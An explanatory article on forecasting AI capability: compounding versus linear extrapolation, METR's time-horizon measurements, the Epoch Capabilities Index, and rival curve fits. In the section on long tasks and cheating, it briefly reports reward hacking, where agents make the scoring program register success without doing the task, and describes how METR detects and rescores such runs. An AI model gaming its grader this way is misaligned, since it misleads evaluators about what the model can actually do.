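# Forecasting AI capability and cost: compounding trends and linear plans

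## Compounding growth, linear plans and the gap between them

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how well systems will perform at a future date and what that performance will cost, usually by extending a series of past measurements. Many of these series have changed by a roughly constant factor each year, doubling or tripling. But the people who draw up budgets, product roadmaps and capacity plans often assume that next year will add about as much as last year did. The two assumptions give similar answers over a few months, but over three years they can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

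One widely used series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks and run AI systems on the same tasks. They then estimate each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's more recent *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a shorter doubling time of four months.

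### The formulas

A quantity grows linearly when it changes by a constant amount per unit of time. If it stands at y₀ today and gains an amount a each year, then after t years it stands at

y(t) = y₀ + a × t

A linear plan is a plan that rests on this formula. A quantity compounds, or grows exponentially, when it changes by a constant factor per unit of time. With a yearly factor g,

y(t) = y₀ × g^t

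The same formula covers decline. A price that halves every year compounds with g = 0.5. If the price was $200 last year and is $100 now, compounding gives $50 next year and $25 the year after. A planner who instead repeats last year's $100 drop forecasts a price of zero next year and a negative price after that.

People quote compounding rates as an annual growth factor g, a percentage or a doubling time, and each can be converted into the others. Growth in per cent per year is (g − 1) × 100. The doubling time in months is T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, so g = 2^(12/T). A quantity with a doubling time of seven months doubles 12/7, or about 1.71, times a year, which multiplies it by 2^1.71, or about 3.28.

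| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Growth per year | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 years | 1.05 | 5% | 1.16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 100% | 8 |
| 7 months | 3.28 | 228% | 35 |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | 512 |

Investors estimate doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. This works well at 5% growth, where it gives 14 years. At 228%, it gives less than four months when the correct answer is seven, so it is no use for most AI series.

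### A worked example

Suppose the best system today handles one-hour tasks, and that task length doubles every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.28 each year. A year ago the best system handled tasks of about 18 minutes, so the past year added 42 minutes. A planner who expects the same gain every year adds 42 minutes three times and predicts about 3.1 hours in three years. A planner who expects the same growth factor multiplies by 3.28 three times and predicts about 35 hours, close to a working week.

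If the length of task the best AI system can handle doubles every four months and is now one hour, it was seven and a half minutes a year ago. Repeating last year's gain in each of the next three years would bring it to 3.6 hours. Continued doubling would bring it to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

The table follows both cases as the lead time, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks, gets longer. All predictions are in hours.

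| Lead time | Linear, 7-month case | Compounding, 7-month case | Linear, 4-month case | Compounding, 4-month case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.68 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 35 | 3.6 | 512 |

At three months, in the seven-month case, the methods differ by about ten minutes. Nobody can measure a single system that precisely. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would move a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A linear planner will therefore rarely be able to tell from one quarter's results that the method is wrong. Revising the forecast annually does not correct the error. Each year the planner predicts growth by a factor of 1.7 but the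 quantity grows by a factor of 3.3, so the forecast is about half the true figure and the shortfall in hours gets larger each time.

The linear columns also barely change with the rate of growth, giving 3.1 hours in one case and 3.6 in the other, so a planner who extrapolates this way loses most of the information in the past trend. A quantity that started above zero cannot have gained more last year than its present value, so repeating last year's gain three times can never yield more than four times today's level, however steep the past trend was.

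### Errors in the rate

Compounding forecasts have a weakness too, because a small error in the doubling time also compounds. The prediction depends on how many doublings fit into the lead time. With a doubling time of four months, three years contain nine doublings, so a forecast that starts at one hour reaches 512 hours. If the true doubling time is 10% longer, at 4.4 months, there are only 8.2 doublings and the prediction drops to about 290 hours. If it is 10% shorter, there are ten and the prediction rises to 1,024 hours.

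A ten per cent change in the doubling time is realistic. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time changed by less than that in every variation, although the available data could not rule out one bias the author names, that stronger human testers may have worked on the harder tasks. The original estimate had a wider statistical uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. Starting from one hour, the slow end of that interval gives about 24 hours after three years, and the fast end about 97. That range makes planning difficult, but all of it is far above the linear answer of three hours.

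An error in the starting level matters much less. If today's system handles half-hour tasks rather than one-hour tasks, every later prediction halves too, and each milestone arrives one doubling time late. Even a tenfold error delays milestones by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months each. This is why Kwa and colleagues could still broadly conclude that AI systems would within a decade do much software work that takes people days or weeks, even if all their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten.

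For the same reason, an error in the doubling time changes the forecast date for reaching a target less than it changes the forecast level on a given date. The time needed to get from y₀ to a target Y is T × log₂(Y/y₀), where T is the doubling time, so a 10% error in T changes that time by 10%. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months if the doubling time is seven months and 30 months if it is four. The linear plan, which adds 42 minutes a year, would take nearly 240 years.

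### "Last year plus 5%"

In everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "fast", which obscures the fact that an organisation's plans can compound slowly. A finance department that sets each budget at last year's figure plus 5% is compounding, with a doubling time of 14 years. Applied to the one-hour system, that rule gives 1.16 hours after three years. This is well below the linear plan, which the 5% rule would take more than eighty years to overtake.

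Forecasters who agree that a trend is exponential can still differ by more than they expect, so the practical dispute is often about the rate. In the worked example, the compounding forecast with a seven-month doubling time is about 11 times its linear counterpart after three years. The compounding forecast with a four-month doubling time is more than 14 times the seven-month one.

### Logarithmic scales and the rival curves

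On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the compounding formula gives

log y(t) = log y₀ + t × log g

which is the equation of a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Linear growth, on the same scale, bends over and flattens. Kwa and colleagues used this property to get their doubling time: they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date and converted the slope. Their series runs from two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model of 2025. On an ordinary scale nearly all of those points would lie flat along the bottom of the chart. The price of the logarithmic scale is that large misses look small, since a point only slightly below the line may be at half the predicted value.

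A series that looks straight on such a chart may still belong to a different curve. The main rival on the slow side is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the date of the midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, and k is the growth rate at the start. At any moment the quantity grows at k times the share of the ceiling still left, so at a tenth of the ceiling it still grows at 90% of its original rate. At the midpoint it is half what the original exponential would have reached, and it can only double once more. This makes the logistic curve difficult for forecasters, because most of the evidence of a slowdown appears when most of the growth is over. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's series as of early February 2026 and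 put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, but acknowledged that a plateau was not certain. Taken literally, the fit implies that time horizons will never exceed twice their June 2025 level. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks and the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 70 months. Hyperbolic growth, with the formula b/(t₀ − t), likewise becomes infinite at a finite date t₀. No real quantity can become infinite, so such curves can at best describe a limited period. A double exponential, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, is also faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

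A simpler possibility is that the quantity compounds at one rate until some event and at a higher rate afterwards, which gives two straight segments with a kink on a log scale. In a short series, a kink is hard to tell from a smooth upward bend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared eight candidate shapes on four measures. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the measures, but several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The difference matters to a forecaster because the doubling time stays constant after a kink but keeps shortening along a bend.

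### The choice of unit

Whether a series looks linear or exponential can depend on the unit. A capability index, such as the prominent Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch AI treats the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It also notes that, when the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, if a series of models gains a steady ten points a year, the same progress is linear in index points and exponential in hours, with the time horizon doubling every six months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper whose method the ECI applies, found a linear rise in estimated capability over time, which is compatible with the exponential growth in METR's data.

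Growth in index points can't be described as a constant factor, because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI anchored the scale by choosing 130 for the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and other choices would change the ratio between the two scores. Hours and dollars have a natural zero, so "twice as long" and "half the price" have a definite meaning.

Hours of human time are not a neutral measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people roughly 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A constant doubling time thus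 need not mean constant progress against difficulty, and it is hard to give a definite meaning to the claim that "AI capability" itself grows exponentially. For planning, the sensible unit is usually the one in which somebody has to commit resources, such as dollars for a budget or hours for staffing.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about exponential AI progress often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is whether a trend has compounded so far. Measurements can settle this for the period the data cover, if the unit is stated and the exponential is compared with rival curves.

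Whether the trend continues depends on how long its causes, such as spending, computing power and new research ideas, can keep growing. A long straight line on a logarithmic chart is some evidence that these causes have been steady, but it does not show when one of them will run short.

Forecasting what the trend will make possible requires estimating feasibility thresholds, the levels of capability, reliability and cost at which a given application becomes usable. The reliability requirement alone can shift the forecast date considerably. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success doubled at almost the same pace as those at 50% but were four to six times shorter. At seven months per doubling, a user who needs 80% success therefore waits another 14 to 18 months for tasks of the same length. Real work may also differ from test tasks in ways that no constant factor captures.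 Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. METR's November 2026 update tested this sort of work by having models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

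## Measured series of AI capability

A forecaster needs a series that spans several years, in a unit with room to grow, to decide whether AI capability has compounded so far. Most benchmark results meet neither requirement. They are the percentage of a test's questions that a system gets right, so once the best systems get nearly everything right, the forecaster has to switch to a harder test, where scores start near the bottom again. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of systems many years ahead, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge those systems.

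### Percentage scores

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off near the top even if the underlying ability keeps growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, which leaves room for only one more doubling.

The ceiling can hide compounding completely. Suppose a system succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and its time horizon then keeps doubling at a steady pace. Under the statistical model METR uses, and if the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, success on one-hour and eight-hour tasks develops like this:

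| Doublings so far | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 64% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 77% | 36% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 92% | 64% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 95% | 77% |
| 6 | 64 hours | 97% | 86% |

The time horizon grew at a constant rate throughout, but the gain from each doubling varies with task length. On the one-hour tasks, the first doubling adds 14 points and the sixth adds two, so anyone who saw only that column would conclude that progress had almost stopped. On the eight-hour tasks, the gains get larger over the first three doublings, which looks like acceleration.

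Real scores have the same ambiguity. A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put the best result on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, at about 64% when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025 and at 75% when GPT-5 appeared that August. That is a gain of 11 percentage points, a 17% rise in the success rate, a 31% cut in the failure rate, or a 69% rise in the odds of success. The two percentages don't show which of these will stay constant.

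Statisticians often replace a percentage p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no ceiling. In the table above, each doubling adds about 0.6 to the log-odds in both columns. But the choice of scale affects the conclusion. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, a gap between two systems on the old test corresponded to a gap 1.31 times as large on the new one. In log-odds the ratio was 0.98, and in logarithms of the score it was 1.98. Costa does not treat log-odds as the only correct scale, partly because MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the answer options.

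### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids the ceiling by rating each task by how long it takes people, which has no upper limit. This should work because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The resulting chart has become central to AI forecasting. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called the underlying benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable systems.

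To measure how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen count about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

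AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Each gets a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps, and makes six independent runs per task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic regression for each system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α measures the system's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

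METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a gap of 2.45 doublings. That makes β about 0.57 (1.39 divided by 2.45) and α about 4.0. METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it fits the straight line that gives the doubling time. Fithian and Nguyen stress that the dates play no part in estimating any single time horizon, so the method does not build exponential growth into the data. They do not dispute the growth itself.

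A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR's agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. The human times are for people new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be quicker, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need.

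### Values and doubling times

METR (2026) moved to a second task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, which has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the first. The table gives the main values on the new suite. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
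| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR published all of these values before it corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March 2026, so its later figures differ somewhat. On 8 May it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon from METR's chart as four hours.

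The doubling time depends heavily on the year the fit begins. The last column shows the second suite's doubling times as growth over three years.

| Start of fit | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, second suite | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 48 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 330 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 5,300 |

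METR did not re-run the systems from before 2023, so the 2019 row for the second suite uses their old values. METR gives no interval for the fits that start in 2024. Only 11 systems measured on the second suite set a record when they appeared, and GPT-4 was one of them, so the 89-day figure is based on at most ten systems. The fit from 2023 is the safest basis for a fast forecast because it has an interval and uses a single suite, but its interval alone puts the three-year factor anywhere from about 110 to 1,200.

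### From 50% to 80% and beyond

On the first suite, GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, in line with the ratio Kwa and colleagues had found. The ratio for o3 was 4.6, according to the figures tdo quotes. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve gives time horizons of about nine minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%.

METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, and if the curve keeps its shape that far out, going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes about eight doublings, or almost three years at 131 days per doubling.

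The failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Nguyen found the same pattern across the whole dataset. 83% of system-task pairs had the same outcome in every run, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. A user who retries a failed task will therefore gain less than the 50% figure suggests. But a user who learns which tasks a system can handle may get high reliability on those tasks well before the 80% time horizon is as long as they are.

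### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI both apply item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In this theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and the statistician estimates both together. Unlike the time horizon, the ECI does not tie ability to an outside quantity such as human time, according to Fithian and Nguyen. That lets Epoch AI combine many different tests, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

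The index has risen in a nearly straight line. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the gain at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

In METR's regression, the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), where α is a system's ability and β is the slope. If β is the same for every system, adding a constant amount to α each year multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor, so steady gains in index points can accompany a constant doubling time. A shared β is a reasonable assumption, since Fithian and Nguyen found that it predicted success better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

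Forecasters use the rate of five index points per doubling as a rule of thumb, which Naam gives for the 80% time horizon, based on the models in METR's sample:

new time horizon = old time horizon × 2^(points gained / 5)

At five points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year amounts to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon, which multiplies it by seven and gives a doubling time of 130 days. OpenAI's gain of 16.4 points a year multiplies it by almost ten and gives a doubling time of 111 days. The 130-day doubling time is almost identical to METR's 131 days since 2023, but that is weak confirmation, because the conversion rate comes from systems that appear in both series. The estimate is also sensitive to that rate. At six points per doubling, 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by five, and at four points per doubling, by eleven.

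Forecasters now use the rule to estimate time horizons too long for METR's task suite to measure. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, applied it to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the best available systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's tasks only go up to about 30 hours, so the estimate assumes that the rule's conversion rate also holds for longer tasks, which nobody has checked.

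Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have also been rising faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company, estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). By the rule of thumb, that would nearly halve the doubling time of the time horizon.

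This may not apply to the whole field. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors, which does not advance the frontier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify the interpretation.

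Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither series measures how fast capability grows. That would require an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so a small step in a score may be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Scores can still rank systems. His argument also doesn't rule out forecasts that time horizons will reach a given length by a given date, because these can be checked against the measured length in hours.

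### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

Fithian and Nguyen replaced the straight line in METR's regression with a flexible curve shared by all 26 systems. They found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely more difficult for AI. The flat stretch also appeared in a second model that gave each task its own difficulty as well, so that two 20-minute tasks could differ.

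To check whether the extra flexibility was just fitting noise, they split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models on four and predicted success on the fifth. Both new models scored better than the METR-style baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the corrected time horizons for these systems fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same results, so the time horizons of the newest systems hardly depend on METR's straight-line assumption.

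The paper also plots the ability scores from its second model without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's straight line is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, but a less accurate record of human hours because of the flat stretch.

Fithian and Nguyen assume that the tasks represent real software work and that METR timed them properly. They also warn that longer tasks may bring new flat or steep stretches. Outside software, the time a task takes humans may be a poor predictor of AI success. They cite a METR study that found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and later work by Mertens and colleagues that found human time predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

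### Changing the test in mid-series

When a testing organisation replaces its tasks, a change in the trend may come from the new tasks. Costa examined this for METR's two suites, using the seven systems with results on both. One doubling on the first suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing the first suite's doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.21 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the 131 and 89 days METR measured on the second. Nearly all of the apparent speed-up between the suites therefore comes from the change of tasks. METR similarly explains that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this accounted for only a small share of the differences.

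By METR's values, the time horizon rose about 10-fold on the first suite and 17-fold on the second from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it rose 5.2-fold and 5.3-fold. The results therefore differ mostly on GPT-4's time horizon, which lies in the range where Fithian and Nguyen found human time least informative. On both suites, the doubling time between the two Claude models is just under four months, but that figure rests on two systems with wide uncertainty intervals, and the suites share 155 tasks, some in revised form.

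Seven systems are also too few to establish the conversion rate. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in scale between the suites would take about 31 systems with results on both. To make future revisions comparable, he recommends choosing in advance a set of systems or tasks that covers the whole range of scores and testing it on both versions.

Costa's wider audit covered 62 AI systems up to August 2026. METR had measured 26 of them, all closed models that outsiders can use but not download. None of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon, and only seven systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's second suite. These share the same tasks and scoring, so an error in either would affect all of them, and Costa does not count them as independent replications. A forecast that names the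 suite, version and scoring rules can still be tested, and Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. A date for "human-level AI" read off the same chart has much less evidence to support it.

### Long tasks, estimated times and cheating

The newest systems are the hardest to measure because METR has few tasks that they fail. Its second suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. According to Fithian and Nguyen, 29% of the suite's tasks have an expert's estimate or similar value instead of a measured time.

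Overestimating every task's length by the same factor would not change the measured growth rate, but an error confined to long tasks would, because it affects only the time horizons of recent systems. If poor estimates had made Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon twice as long as it should be, correcting them would raise the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 from 113 days to 193, which is close to the long-run trend since 2019.

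The shortage also widens the intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's upper bound is about four times its lower bound, while Opus 4.6's is more than 12 times its lower bound. At its lower bound of 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 would be no better than the central estimate for its predecessor. Cotra describes the benchmark as nearly saturated and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. A time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but the tasks available to measure it run out, so METR's series now has a problem similar to that of percentage scores.

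Scores also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. An agent may make the scoring program register a success without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. It also removed or revised tasks in the second suite that were easy to exploit. Given the slope of GPT-5's curve, a scoring rule that raised success from 50% to 60% at one task length, and by an equivalent amount at all others, would lengthen the time horizon by about 64%. That is roughly three months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. If cheating became more common in newer systems and reviewers missed it, the measured trend would be too steep. Scoring all systems consistently therefore matters more for estimating the growth rate than how strict the rule is.

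*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds far longer tasks than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Longer tasks can restore some resolution at the top of the scale. The open-ended tasks test whether the trend holds where a program cannot simply check the answer. The results there are weaker, with models doing worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

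## Statistical tests of the shape of the curve

Forecasters can fit an exponential to any rising series, so a doubling time does not show that the series compounds. To test the shape, they fit different curves to the same data and compare the errors, preferably on results that came out after the fit. METR's time horizons are the usual test case.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves

Kwa and colleagues compared three curves on the 11 frontier systems they had at the time. The exponential reached an R² of at least 0.96 in every variation of the data and method they tried. A hyperbola and a straight line in hours both fitted poorly. They did not fit curves with more parameters, because with so few systems such curves would probably fit the noise. They also considered a logistic curve unusable, because without signs of levelling off they thought it essentially impossible to predict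 whether or when a plateau would come.

An R² of 0.96 is easier to reach when a series covers such a wide range, nearly 12 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes. If the systems are spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.96 still allows a typical error of about 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. A fit that close rules out linear growth in hours, but errors of that size can hide a moderate bend in either direction.

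*Think Fast* (2026) made the same comparison on a separate series, which measures the time horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The exponential had an R² of 0.87, the hyperbola 0.82 and the straight line 0.46. The date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite moved a great deal when the researchers refitted it to resampled data, and they chose the exponential partly because it was more stable. Stability is a good reason to forecast with the exponential, but it doesn't show that the hyperbola is wrong.

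### A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most developed case that progress is levelling off. It later became a conference position paper titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The data are METR's results for 15 systems that set records when they appeared, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

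Ge and colleagues' simplest model is a single logistic curve with its midpoint, or inflection, on 6 June 2025. Only three of the 15 systems came out after that date (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max), so the evidence of a slowdown comes from releases in a span of less than six months. Ge and colleagues believe they are contradicting METR, which they say had found a midpoint far in the future. In the appendix they cite, METR claims only that nobody could predict a plateau from the data.

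Their second model splits capability into two abilities and multiplies them:

time horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

The base ability comes from scaling up data and model size. The reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem in steps, and it counts as zero for models without that training. Each ability follows its own logistic curve. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter exactly a year after the midpoint of the single curve. On this account, base ability flattened because further scaling became too expensive, and growth then came from reasoning, because new techniques tend to improve fastest soon after they are introduced.

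Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines (flexible piecewise curves) for the two abilities. The table gives each model's mean squared error. The last column gives the square root of that error, a typical miss in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
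| Two abilities, spline | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two abilities, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential. But METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues chose their logistic curve to minimise errors in the time horizon itself. They then scored both curves on the second measure. Two hypothetical misses show how much this changes:

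| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2 seconds), predicted 100 times too high | 11 | 44 |
| GPT-5 (137 minutes), predicted 10% too high | 188 | 0.02 |

When a curve is fitted to errors in minutes, a small percentage error on GPT-5 counts far more than an enormous one on GPT-2, so the fit depends almost entirely on the systems of 2024 and 2025. When it is fitted to errors in logarithms, each system counts according to the factor by which the curve misses it, and METR's line is somewhat less accurate on the newest systems because it also has to match the old ones. Somebody planning next year's staffing may reasonably care about errors in hours, but logarithmic errors are the natural choice for testing whether a quantity has grown by a constant factor. A fair comparison would fit both curves to the same kind of error, which Ge and colleagues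 did not do for this pair.

The bottom row of the table also shows that the scores depend on more than the curve's shape. The two-ability exponential has more parameters than METR's line, yet its error is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted it to the successes and failures on individual tasks, rather than by minimising the error in the table.

All these errors are also in-sample, meaning that each curve was scored on the same systems it was fitted to. This favors a curve with three adjustable parameters, like the logistic, over a line with two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and mainly want to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

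### The logistic forecast against later systems

A curve with its midpoint in June 2025 implies that time horizons will at most double after that date. On METR's first task suite, o3 and GPT-5, released shortly before and after June 2025, had time horizons of about two hours, so the curve's ceiling is about four hours.

On the second suite, the values for the same two systems imply a ceiling between four and seven hours. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is well above that, at about 12 hours, but its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, so this result alone does not rule out a ceiling of six or seven hours.

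Time horizons at 80% success provide a better test, because METR has more tasks of the relevant length. At the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, a ceiling of seven hours at 50% corresponds to at most an hour and three quarters at 80%. By Naam's reading, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. Unless that is more than double the true value, AI systems have passed the ceiling of the single logistic curve. A plateau may still come, and refitting the curve with the 2026 systems would give a later midpoint.

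The two-ability model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. If Costa's factor of 1.21 correctly converts the forecast to the second suite, the model implies a time horizon of roughly 12 hours in mid-2026 and a ceiling of around 25 hours. METR's suite has no tasks much longer than that, so it can barely distinguish such a plateau from continued growth.

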